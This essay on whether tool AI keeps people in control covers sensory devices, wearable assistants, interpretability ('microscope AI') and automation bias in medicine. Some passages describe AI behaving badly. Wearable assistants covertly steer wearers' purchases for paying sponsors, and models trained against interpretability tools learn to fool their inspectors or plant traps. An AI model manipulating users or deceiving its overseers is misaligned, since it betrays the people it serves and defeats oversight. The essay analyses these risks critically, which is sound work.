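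Later researchers disagree about whether this amounts to seeing. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training* reports that seven of 18 blind people who trained for three months with a tactile device had sensations of flashing light. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, argue that such devices let people "read" the world, because users learn to translate a code, gradually doing so automatically. *A self-training program for sensory substitution devices* notes that the devices have not caught on widely among blind people, although smartphones have largely dealt with the cost and bulk of the early equipment.

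Other devices supply information for which humans have no natural sense. The feelSpace belt has vibrators all the way round and buzzes on whichever side faces north. König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, had nine people wear one for all their waking hours for seven weeks, while five others practised navigation without one. One wearer reported that "space is getting wider and deeper", and the wearers' trust in their own navigation rose over the weeks. But the researchers found no significant improvement in the wearers' ability to walk back to the start of a winding path.

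Users' confidence grew without a measured gain in skill, which is a reason to worry about relying on users to judge their own devices. However, the test was weak because the groups were small and the paths were only 19 to 22 metres long. A later team pointed out that people could have found their way back over such short distances by their sense of balance alone.

In a later study, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023), 27 people trained with the belt for six weeks. They and 26 others then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours. The belt group's median error in pointing to buildings was about 10 degrees smaller, and its median time to find a route was 44 seconds shorter. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The belt group did far better at pointing north, but this means little because the researchers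 had not told the other group where north was. The other group also had no six-week training, so some of the belt group's advantage may have come from weeks of paying attention to directions.

Rats can learn to use an added sense delivered directly to the brain. In *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017) put four infrared detectors on rats' heads and connected them to electrodes in the part of the brain that handles touch. The rats took about four days to learn which of four ports was giving off infrared light. In an earlier study, rats with a single detector needed about 22 days, presumably because one detector reveals little about direction until the animal turns its head. The implant did not make the rats worse at judging the width of a gap with their whiskers.

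A harder task required rats to find the one port that showed both infrared and visible light. The first three struggled and often ran to the first infrared light they noticed. The researchers then used a larger chamber and made the detectors less sensitive, and the next three rats learned the task in about four sessions. A person wearing such a device would want to lower the sensitivity themselves.

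In 2025 Chinese researchers made contact lenses that extend sight without a computer. The lenses contain particles that turn near-infrared light into visible light, as Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light* reported. Wearers could detect flashing signals and tell which direction the light came from, according to Scimex's *Infrared contact lenses could let us see in the dark*. The images are very blurred, DW noted, and the lenses are much weaker than night-vision goggles. They work better with the eyes closed, because infrared passes through the eyelids more easily than visible light does, so wearers have to take the lenses out to stop the signal.

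### What the proposal assumes

Sensory enhancement keeps people in control only if perceiving is separate from deciding, the device adds information without choosing what the user perceives, and the user can learn what errors the device makes. The experiments cast some doubt on all three conditions.

Some of the people in White and colleagues' chair ducked when a turn of the camera's zoom lever suddenly enlarged the picture, though nothing was coming towards them. They reacted before they could decide anything. A compass belt leaves far more room for decision, since someone who knows where north is can still take any road. When people have time to think, they can decide how to act on what they perceive, but in an emergency a device that gives false signals can directly cause a wrong move.

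Mann's own clothing shows how a device can begin to filter what its wearer notices. *Humanistic Intelligence*, his essay from the late 1990s, describes a radar that made a person approaching from behind feel like pressure on his back. The pressure depended only on the person's distance, and went from faint at 20 or 30 metres to hard to ignore within stabbing distance. Mann then added a rear-facing camera and software that used the radar to set how brightly the rear view appeared in his glasses. The software looked for objects moving towards him, which is sensible because most things behind a walking person are getting farther away. But it would barely have registered someone following him at a constant distance.

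*Perception of Graphical Virtual Environments by Blind Users* makes a similar distinction between sensory substitution, which gives users low-level information that they must interpret themselves, and other aids, which process the scene and describe it. A spoken description needs almost no training, so most buyers will probably prefer it. But a person who hears only "the path is clear" doesn't get the low-level information that might have revealed a mistake.

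Whether people can learn a device's errors depends on the kind of error. When people have two cues to the same thing, such as two cues to an object's distance, they often average them and give more weight to the steadier one. If the errors of the two cues are independent and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the most precise average gives the first cue this weight:

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

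Suppose a person's eyes judge distance with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a device does so with 1 metre. The device gets 80% of the weight in the combined estimate, which has a standard deviation of about 0.9 metres, better than either alone. If the device always reads 3 metres too far, the combined estimate will be 2.4 metres too far on average but just as steady as before. The wearer therefore cannot detect a constant error from how steady their estimates are, and needs an independent check, such as reaching for the object.

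In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people an hour's training in judging distance from the pitch of a tone. When the researchers made a familiar visual cue noisier, people relied on it less, so they had learned something about how reliable each cue was. But only 31 of 63 people judged distance more precisely with the tone and the visual cue together than with the better one alone, compared with 52 of 70 for two familiar visual cues. The 63 exclude 12 people who had learned the tones backwards or could not use them precisely enough.

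Longer training might help the other half. Mann reported that some wearable devices took years to feel natural, so he asked designers to keep the interface constant. Monthly software updates can change a device's errors faster than people learn them.

### From a telescope to whispered advice

A telescope meets the assumptions well. An astronomer points it and sees whatever is there. Any coloured fringes it adds around bright stars appear every night, so the astronomer learns to discount them. It shows only a small part of the sky, but the edge of the view makes that obvious, and anyone in doubt can check the sky without it.

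A hearing aid that picks out one speaker in a noisy restaurant has to remove other sounds, so a person or software must choose whose voice to keep. The wearer could choose by looking at someone and pressing a button, or software could work out who is taking turns in conversation with the wearer and keep that voice. The automatic method is more convenient, but it may silence a friend who calls from the next table.

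The wearer would probably notice a garbled voice but not a missing one. They can find out what was removed only if they sometimes hear the room unfiltered, so a careful designer would let some background sound through or let the wearer restore all of it at a touch. Glasses have the same problem. Mann proposed a pair that replaces unwanted advertising with something more useful to the wearer. If the software mistook a road-closure notice for an advertisement, the wearer would see a plausible picture in its place and have no reason to look again.

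Glasses that label faces give the wearer a conclusion rather than a signal to interpret. A wearer who forgets faces is unlikely to notice a wrong name, because it looks as convincing as a right one. Software that marks suspected tumours on a scan creates a similar difficulty for doctors. The glasses could show a stored photograph beside the name, so that the wearer can compare it with the person in front of them. A label such as "unreliable" leaves the wearer less free than a name does to decide how to greet someone.

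A voice that whispers "offer her ten per cent less" during a negotiation is no longer sensory enhancement, because the machine has chosen an action for the person to carry out. It still counts as tool AI because the person can refuse, but they have perhaps two seconds to do so while keeping up the conversation, and they can't ask for reasons without the other person noticing. A written plan leaves more room for oversight, even if it came from the same model.

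### Influence on behalf of someone else

Louis Rosenberg, an early developer of virtual reality, argues that wearable AI will be a prosthesis and that calling it a tool hides the danger. A tool amplifies what a person does. An AI prosthesis also responds to the person in real time and influences what they do next, which creates a feedback loop. Rosenberg (2026) expects smart glasses, pendants and earbuds to see and hear whatever their wearers do and to offer advice without being asked. The company that runs the device, or a sponsor who pays it, could steer that advice.

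Rosenberg writes that a wearable AI assistant "will feel like a voice in your head". Suppose one recommends running shoes and its wearer hesitates over the price. It has heard them complain about a sore knee all week, so it mentions the knee. If that fails, it offers a discount, and it records what worked. A shop assistant might do much the same, but customers know that a shop assistant wants to sell them something, and they leave the shop afterwards.

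Mann deliberately designed for the same kind of loop. He wrote approvingly in 2001 that the computer uses its wearer's mind and body as one of its peripherals, just as the wearer uses the computer. Rosenberg uses the bicycle as an example of a tool that leaves the rider in control, while Mann and colleagues use it as a model of a good loop because the rider can feel what the bicycle is doing. The two men disagree less than this suggests, because the device in Rosenberg's scenario fails Mann's own test. It observes its wearer closely, while the wearer can't see who is paying for the advice. Mann had also warned in the 1990s that people could use apparatus like his to control or enslave its wearer.

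Rosenberg's essay is a forecast and includes no experiment measuring how strong this influence would be. But sponsors have an incentive to use it, because they could profit even if the voice changed only one purchase in a hundred, and few wearers would notice so small a change in their own behaviour.

One reply is to process everything on the device. Mann wanted people to own, operate and control their wearable computers, partly for privacy. If recordings never leave the glasses, the company can't study them or sell them to a sponsor. But the company could still install a model trained to favour certain products, which would work just as well offline.

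People could also insist on filters they can inspect. A hearing aid might list the sounds it muted in the past hour, and an assistant might show which instructions it was following. Most wearers would never look at this information. Mann and colleagues accept that not everyone wants to understand how a machine works, but they think some people outside the company that makes it should be able to understand it. An independent tester could play the same conversation to an assistant with and without a sponsor's instructions and compare the advice. This would catch a bias that no single wearer could see, provided the company gave the tester the same software it gave its customers.

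An off switch is the simplest protection, and it works as long as people can manage without the device. After wearing his apparatus for many years, Mann found that he relied on it to see properly and might trip or fall if made to take it off. Similarly, someone who needs a hearing aid to follow a conversation can switch off a deceptive filter only by giving up the conversation, unless the maker lets them turn off the advice or filtering separately and keep the amplification.

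Rosenberg proposes laws that would bar conversational agents from using a feedback loop to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Even when people did ask, he would allow such influence only for medical, health and educational uses, with consent in each case. Because these rules restrict persuasion rather than perception, they would not affect compass belts or ordinary hearing aids. They would be harder to apply to broad requests. For example, a person who asks for help getting fit has arguably invited an assistant to recommend a gym, including one that pays for the recommendation. Rosenberg would also require agents to tell users whenever they speak for a third party, or ban conversational advertising altogether. With disclosure, the user would at least learn of the gym's payment in time to ignore the advice.

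## Studying what a model knows instead of letting it act

Rosenberg's rules would limit the output a machine may give its user. Microscope AI makes that output unnecessary, because people learn by studying what is inside the machine.

The idea comes largely from Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Researchers first train a model to predict data, such as the next word of a text, instead of training an agent to get things done. They then use interpretability tools to work out what the numbers inside the network represent, and a person decides what to do with the findings. In Olah's example, Google Translate is a tool when it gives a traveller a translated sentence, but used as a microscope it would show a linguist what the network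 had learned about language in order to translate.

Hubinger accepted that a program could also do the last step. That would give up most of the benefit for human control, because a program that reads the model and acts on what it finds is an agent.

### Whether a model can mislead people who look inside it

Critics of tool AI worried about forecasts that come true by influencing whoever reads them, like the prediction of death that drove a patient to suicide. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Steven Byrnes argued that microscope AI avoids this because the model does not choose its output based on how it will affect people. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers only to make its predictions more accurate, and the training score does not depend on whether those numbers would later enlighten or mislead a reader.

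Another commenter, Gurkenglas, wrote that developers have to give a question-answering system some incentive to be useful, whereas "microscopes cannot help but understand". A third, Ofer, replied that developers have to train a microscope too, and that a network trained to predict the next word also seems to have an incentive to answer well. Ofer thinks a model is a microscope only because of how people use it after training. That seems right, and it means that something could go wrong during training, before anyone looks inside the model.

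Byrnes took this possibility seriously. He had half-joked about training a model in an underground bunker, then cutting the power, digging out the computer and inspecting it. He thought an ambitious system could still leave traps on its hard drive. Gurkenglas suggested teaching the model nothing about the universe, for instance by having it play only an abstract game. Byrnes replied that such a model would be far less useful because it would not understand things like the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

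A more ordinary risk is that developers may train a model on what its inspectors find. Olah also hoped to use interpretability tools during training, to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way, but he and his co-authors warned that this could produce a model that fools the people inspecting it. A developer who wants a trustworthy microscope therefore has to keep the inspectors' opinions out of training, even when they could improve the product.

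### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

In a review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan proposed the game of Go as a test. Players had learned new corner sequences by watching superhuman programs play, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining a program's internals.

Chess has since provided a possible example. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many human chess concepts inside it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that people did not have.

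AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v, whose weighted sum with the activations is higher when more of the concept is present. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that its search rejected, and solved this problem:

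minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. As written, the inequality would hold if every weight were zero, so it also needs a minimum gap between the two sides. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one.

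Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with values of 5 and 3 on the chosen line and 4 and 1 on the rejected one, and the minimum gap was 1. The answer would be v = (0, 0.5), because the second neuron differs by 2 and half of that difference is enough, so the first neuron can be ignored. A single comparison could easily pick out a coincidental difference, so the researchers required the same v to work at every step and against several rejected lines. When AlphaZero's plan was to prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

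They then filtered the concepts for teachability. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They compared the effect with that of training on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's activations, first using AlphaZero's own games and then grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates survived both filters.

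Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on these concepts. Each grandmaster had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
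| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This weakened the defence of Black's king enough that White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

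The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who spent the same time on AlphaZero puzzles unrelated to the concepts. So it can't separate learning a concept from practice, luck in which puzzles came up, or a new habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have primed the players to look for such moves, and call the result a proof of concept. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the players may partly have become better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

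The reported standard error also looks too small. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But results improved for eight concepts, stayed level for three and worsened for two, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of at least 0.3.

The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose which positions to show the grandmasters, who then learned from its moves, which are its output. This method keeps the main safety feature, since AlphaZero chose its moves to win games and not to impress students. But the grandmasters got examples instead of an explanation, and even the researchers found it hard to say why two of the puzzles were examples of the same concept. Someone who learns an idea this way may be able to use it without being able to tell when it is wrong.

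### A blood test from a DNA model

In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described a medical use. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by another company, Prima Mente. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, chemical tags that help regulate genes. It then used the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people from an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

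Goodfire wanted to know what the detection relied on. It first trained probes, small models that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its origin in the genome less accurately. This did not show which facts affected the diagnosis, because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

Goodfire therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into separate features, and traced how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, as earlier research on Alzheimer's suggested.

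The next step was to build a much simpler classifier from this finding. Seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidates. Goodfire repeated its selection on 100 random resamples of the data and kept the 11 candidates that came up at least 90 times. A logistic regression then gives each one a weight and turns the total into a probability:

P(Alzheimer's) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

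A doctor can read 11 weights, which nobody could do with 7 billion parameters. A laboratory can also measure fragment lengths without Pleiades, so if the finding holds up, people can keep using it and discard the model.

Goodfire tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort. It scored 0.78 on a measure called AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, nearly perfect.

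A classifier based on methylation scored 0.55, one based on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.54, and one that combined both with fragment length scored 0.84. Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over better to new patients. That is plausible, but the interval for methylation was 0.29 to 0.79, which overlaps a good deal with the interval for fragment length. Goodfire's final classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain disease.

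Goodfire accepts that fragment length might reflect how people collected the data rather than the disease itself. If a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, and storage changed the fragments, Pleiades and the simple classifier would make the same mistake. Examining the model's internals can't settle the question, because it shows what the model relies on but not why that works, though it does give biologists something specific to test.

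Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that its methods lead to discoveries, and Prima Mente has a commercial interest in showing that its model contains discoveries. Tom McGrath, who worked on both AlphaZero papers, now works at Goodfire. Google DeepMind keeps AlphaZero's code and games private, so outsiders cannot rerun that study in full. It is unclear how much the Alzheimer's finding depended on looking inside Pleiades, because cancer researchers already used fragment lengths and someone might have tried them on Alzheimer's anyway.

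### Internals that people cannot read, or misread

Olah expected interpretability to get harder, then easier, then harder again as models improve. Simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones. Models near human level have clearer concepts, and beyond that level the concepts stay clear but become alien to people. If he is right, the knowledge people most want from a model, which is what they don't already know, is the hardest to interpret. Olah hoped people could still understand much of it with effort.

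Alien concepts may appear earlier than that. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its best play.

People can sometimes understand a model's method even when it is unfamiliar to them. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of arithmetic people do on a clock face. The network used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, and researchers understood the method only afterwards. It helped that the model was tiny and that they already knew how to do the task.

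Misreading a model may be worse than failing to read it, because it leaves the researcher with a false belief. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations, not causes. They also describe image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A researcher who found the part of such a network that responded to fish could easily have missed the role of the fingers.

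The same review says microscope AI requires expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject under study, a combination few scientists have. It also warns that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK parliamentary inquiry that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's opaque reasoning, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false.

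### Knowledge that is too large to explain

Even a correct reading of what a model knows may be too complex for a person to hold in mind. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) describes an attempt to put a chess engine's plans into words. Players were scored by the engine's estimate of their chance of winning at the end of a puzzle. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.622 without help, 0.851 with a tree of the engine's best answers to several possible replies, and 0.813 with a description of that tree in words. With a list of concept names, such as "fork", it scored 0.611.

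Thirty university students also tried a different set of puzzles, on which perfect play would have scored 0.722. They scored 0.437 without help, 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with descriptions from a chess manual. When the opponent always played the expected move, students scored higher with o3's descriptions (0.604) than with the manual's (0.573). This suggests that o3 conveyed the main plan well but left out more than the manual did about what to do when the opponent departed from it.

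In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to find features that were present after a good move and absent after a weaker one, then checked those features on new positions. Many of the features were coincidental details of the position, such as which squares the two queens stood on. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%.

The researchers then had each model propose features as short programs and kept those that appeared more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. This method raised Fable 5's score to 29.6% and also improved scores in Go. Fifteen titled chess players preferred the new explanations 59.9% of the time, but the confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes an even split.

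This method works from an engine's play, not its internals, so an explanation can be true of the position without being the reason the engine chose the move. That hardly matters to a student who wants to play better chess, but it matters to someone trying to work out whether the engine has made a mistake.

Cui and colleagues quote Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, who said that people can still disagree with chess engines but "have lost the ability to explain why". People have studied chess for centuries, and they can see the whole board. A doctor or an economist who disagreed with a much more capable model would usually have less information to work with.

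### Why people might use the model anyway

The file that researchers study could also be run as a tool or an agent, by its owner or by a thief who copied it. In both main examples, the model had another use before researchers studied what it knew: AlphaZero already played chess, and Prima Mente had already built an Alzheimer's detector from Pleiades. Olah accepted that understanding models better would probably speed up AI development, though he thought the safety benefits would outweigh this.

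Asking a model for an answer is also much quicker than finding out how it works. Olah mostly agreed with Gwern that economic incentives favour agents, and thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with them. He hoped researchers might come to care more about understanding their models. Hubinger added that a group of developers with a large lead might be able to take the slower approach for a while.

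In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said that solutions are only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A patient who needs a diagnosis this week has less reason than a mathematician to wait for an explanation.

A clinic could use both methods, taking a diagnosis from Pleiades and calculating the 11-feature score from the same blood sample, and have a doctor look more closely whenever the two disagreed. This could expose mistakes that came from something other than fragment length. If the fragment lengths were misleading, both results would probably be wrong in the same direction, and the doctor would need a different kind of test to detect the error.

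## Whether people can oversee a machine that shapes what they see

Anyone who oversees a machine, like the doctor who checks a diagnosis from Pleiades, needs evidence that would not be wrong for the same reason as the machine's output. They also need the skill and time to judge that evidence, and the power to overrule the machine. A radiologist with an hour for every scan and full authority over the diagnosis will still miss a kind of tumour they never learned to recognise.

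An aid to perception can weaken a person's evidence and skill even if it leaves their time and authority untouched. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches camera video of the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software watches the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. The doctor still sees the whole picture and can in principle spot a polyp that the software missed, but people look where the boxes are. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had such software. The doctor also gets less practice at searching alone, unlike an astronomer with a telescope, who still has to find the faint star.

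### How many errors get through

Suppose a machine errs in 5% of cases, and a person who examines a case attentively catches 70% of its errors. If they examine every case, errors remain in 1.5% of cases. If they defer to the machine 90% of the time, they can catch errors only in the other 10% of cases. They then catch 5% × 10% × 70%, or 0.35%, and errors remain in 4.65% of cases. In general:

errors left = e × (1 − a × c)

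Here e is the machine's error rate, a is the share of cases the person actually examines, and c is the share of errors the person catches in those cases. A company that promises human review of every case has not disclosed either a or c.

If the machine silently leaves something out of view, the person can't catch the error, and c is zero. Suppose such omissions cause two of the five errors in every hundred cases. Someone who examines every case attentively still misses those two and 30% of the other three, so errors remain in 2.9% of cases, nearly twice as many as before.

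Reviewers also add errors by overruling the machine when it is right. If they reject a share f of its correct answers, they add (1 − e) × a × f new errors. With the figures above, review prevents more errors than it adds only if f is below about 3.7%. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, f has to be below about 0.7%. Reviewers therefore need to be more careful as the machine improves, and they have fewer errors to learn from.

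### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Recent experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often examine AI advice less than they should. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

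Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that the doctors would have done better alone. It shows only that they missed many of the errors. They also had no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. But they were free to ignore the advice and knew from their training that it could be wrong, so the result is more worrying than if they had been novices.

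Expertise gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%, although the feedback helped both groups overall.

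So the people who most need help are also the least able to tell when it is bad. A hospital could reserve the software for experts, but this would deprive trainees, who often gain the most when the machine is right.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed this research and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weakly designed ones, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That conclusion seems right for the size of the effect in ordinary practice. Researchers who plant errors in half the cases learn how people respond to an error, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own software makes one.

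### Colonoscopy with the detector switched off

Budzyń and colleagues asked whether regular use of AI makes doctors worse when they work without it. They studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then, as part of a randomised trial, used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

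They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

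On days when the software was on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%. The software seems to have helped compared with days when it was off, but the rate was higher before the clinics introduced it. If unaided doctors in other trials have also become worse, those trials exaggerate the benefit of AI.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested another plausible cause of the decline, a heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busy doctors might withdraw the camera faster and see less. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which would have helped to test this.

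The clinics with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so any loss may have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. This time they measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

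| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the software was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, when results were adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill could disappear once the software is gone. A doctor used to seeing boxes might search less carefully on days without them, then search carefully again once the boxes stop for good. If so, the loss is mainly one of attention, and it would matter most in a clinic where the software fails for an afternoon.

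The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were more than a year further into their careers by the last stage, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that stage. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

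### When the AI decides how many people look

The best evidence that AI can help doctors comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Only scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the rest went to one (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

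The software therefore affected oversight both by determining whether a second person would look at a scan and by showing the remaining reader a score from the start, which indicated what to expect. For scans scoring 8 or more, it also marked suspicious areas, but readers were instructed to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. The trial's designers hoped the scores would create a "beneficial bias" that made readers less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk scans and less likely to miss cancers on high-risk ones.

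Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the result that matters most for safety, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, so they include those that screening missed.

| | With AI | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
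| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its target of showing that AI did not increase them by more than 20%. This evidence is much stronger than that from the colonoscopy studies, because the researchers assigned women to groups at random and followed them for two years.

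The readers did overrule the machine. They were told to recall every woman with a score in the top 1.2% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of these women. But in those cases the software had marked something that an experienced radiologist could examine and reject. Overruling a low score is harder, because the reader has to find a tumour the software hasn't marked, on a scan they have just learned is probably normal.

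*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that in earlier studies with the same software, 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. The rest, roughly one in ten, had lower scores and would have been read by only one radiologist in MASAI. The clinic allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read those scans alone, a sensible precaution given how novices perform when the machine is wrong.

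Screening found fewer cases of invasive lobular cancer in the AI group, 31 against 40. These tumours can be faint on a mammogram. The difference may be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that does not suggest the software scores them too low. An individual radiologist sees too few of these cancers to notice such a gap, so finding it requires counting results across thousands of women.

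MASAI compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed by catching the software's mistakes. It also can't show whether they would notice if an update made the software worse. Most of them had learned to read mammograms before using this software, and a radiologist who trains with it from the beginning may be less skilled at reading mammograms without it.

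### Where a pair beats the better partner

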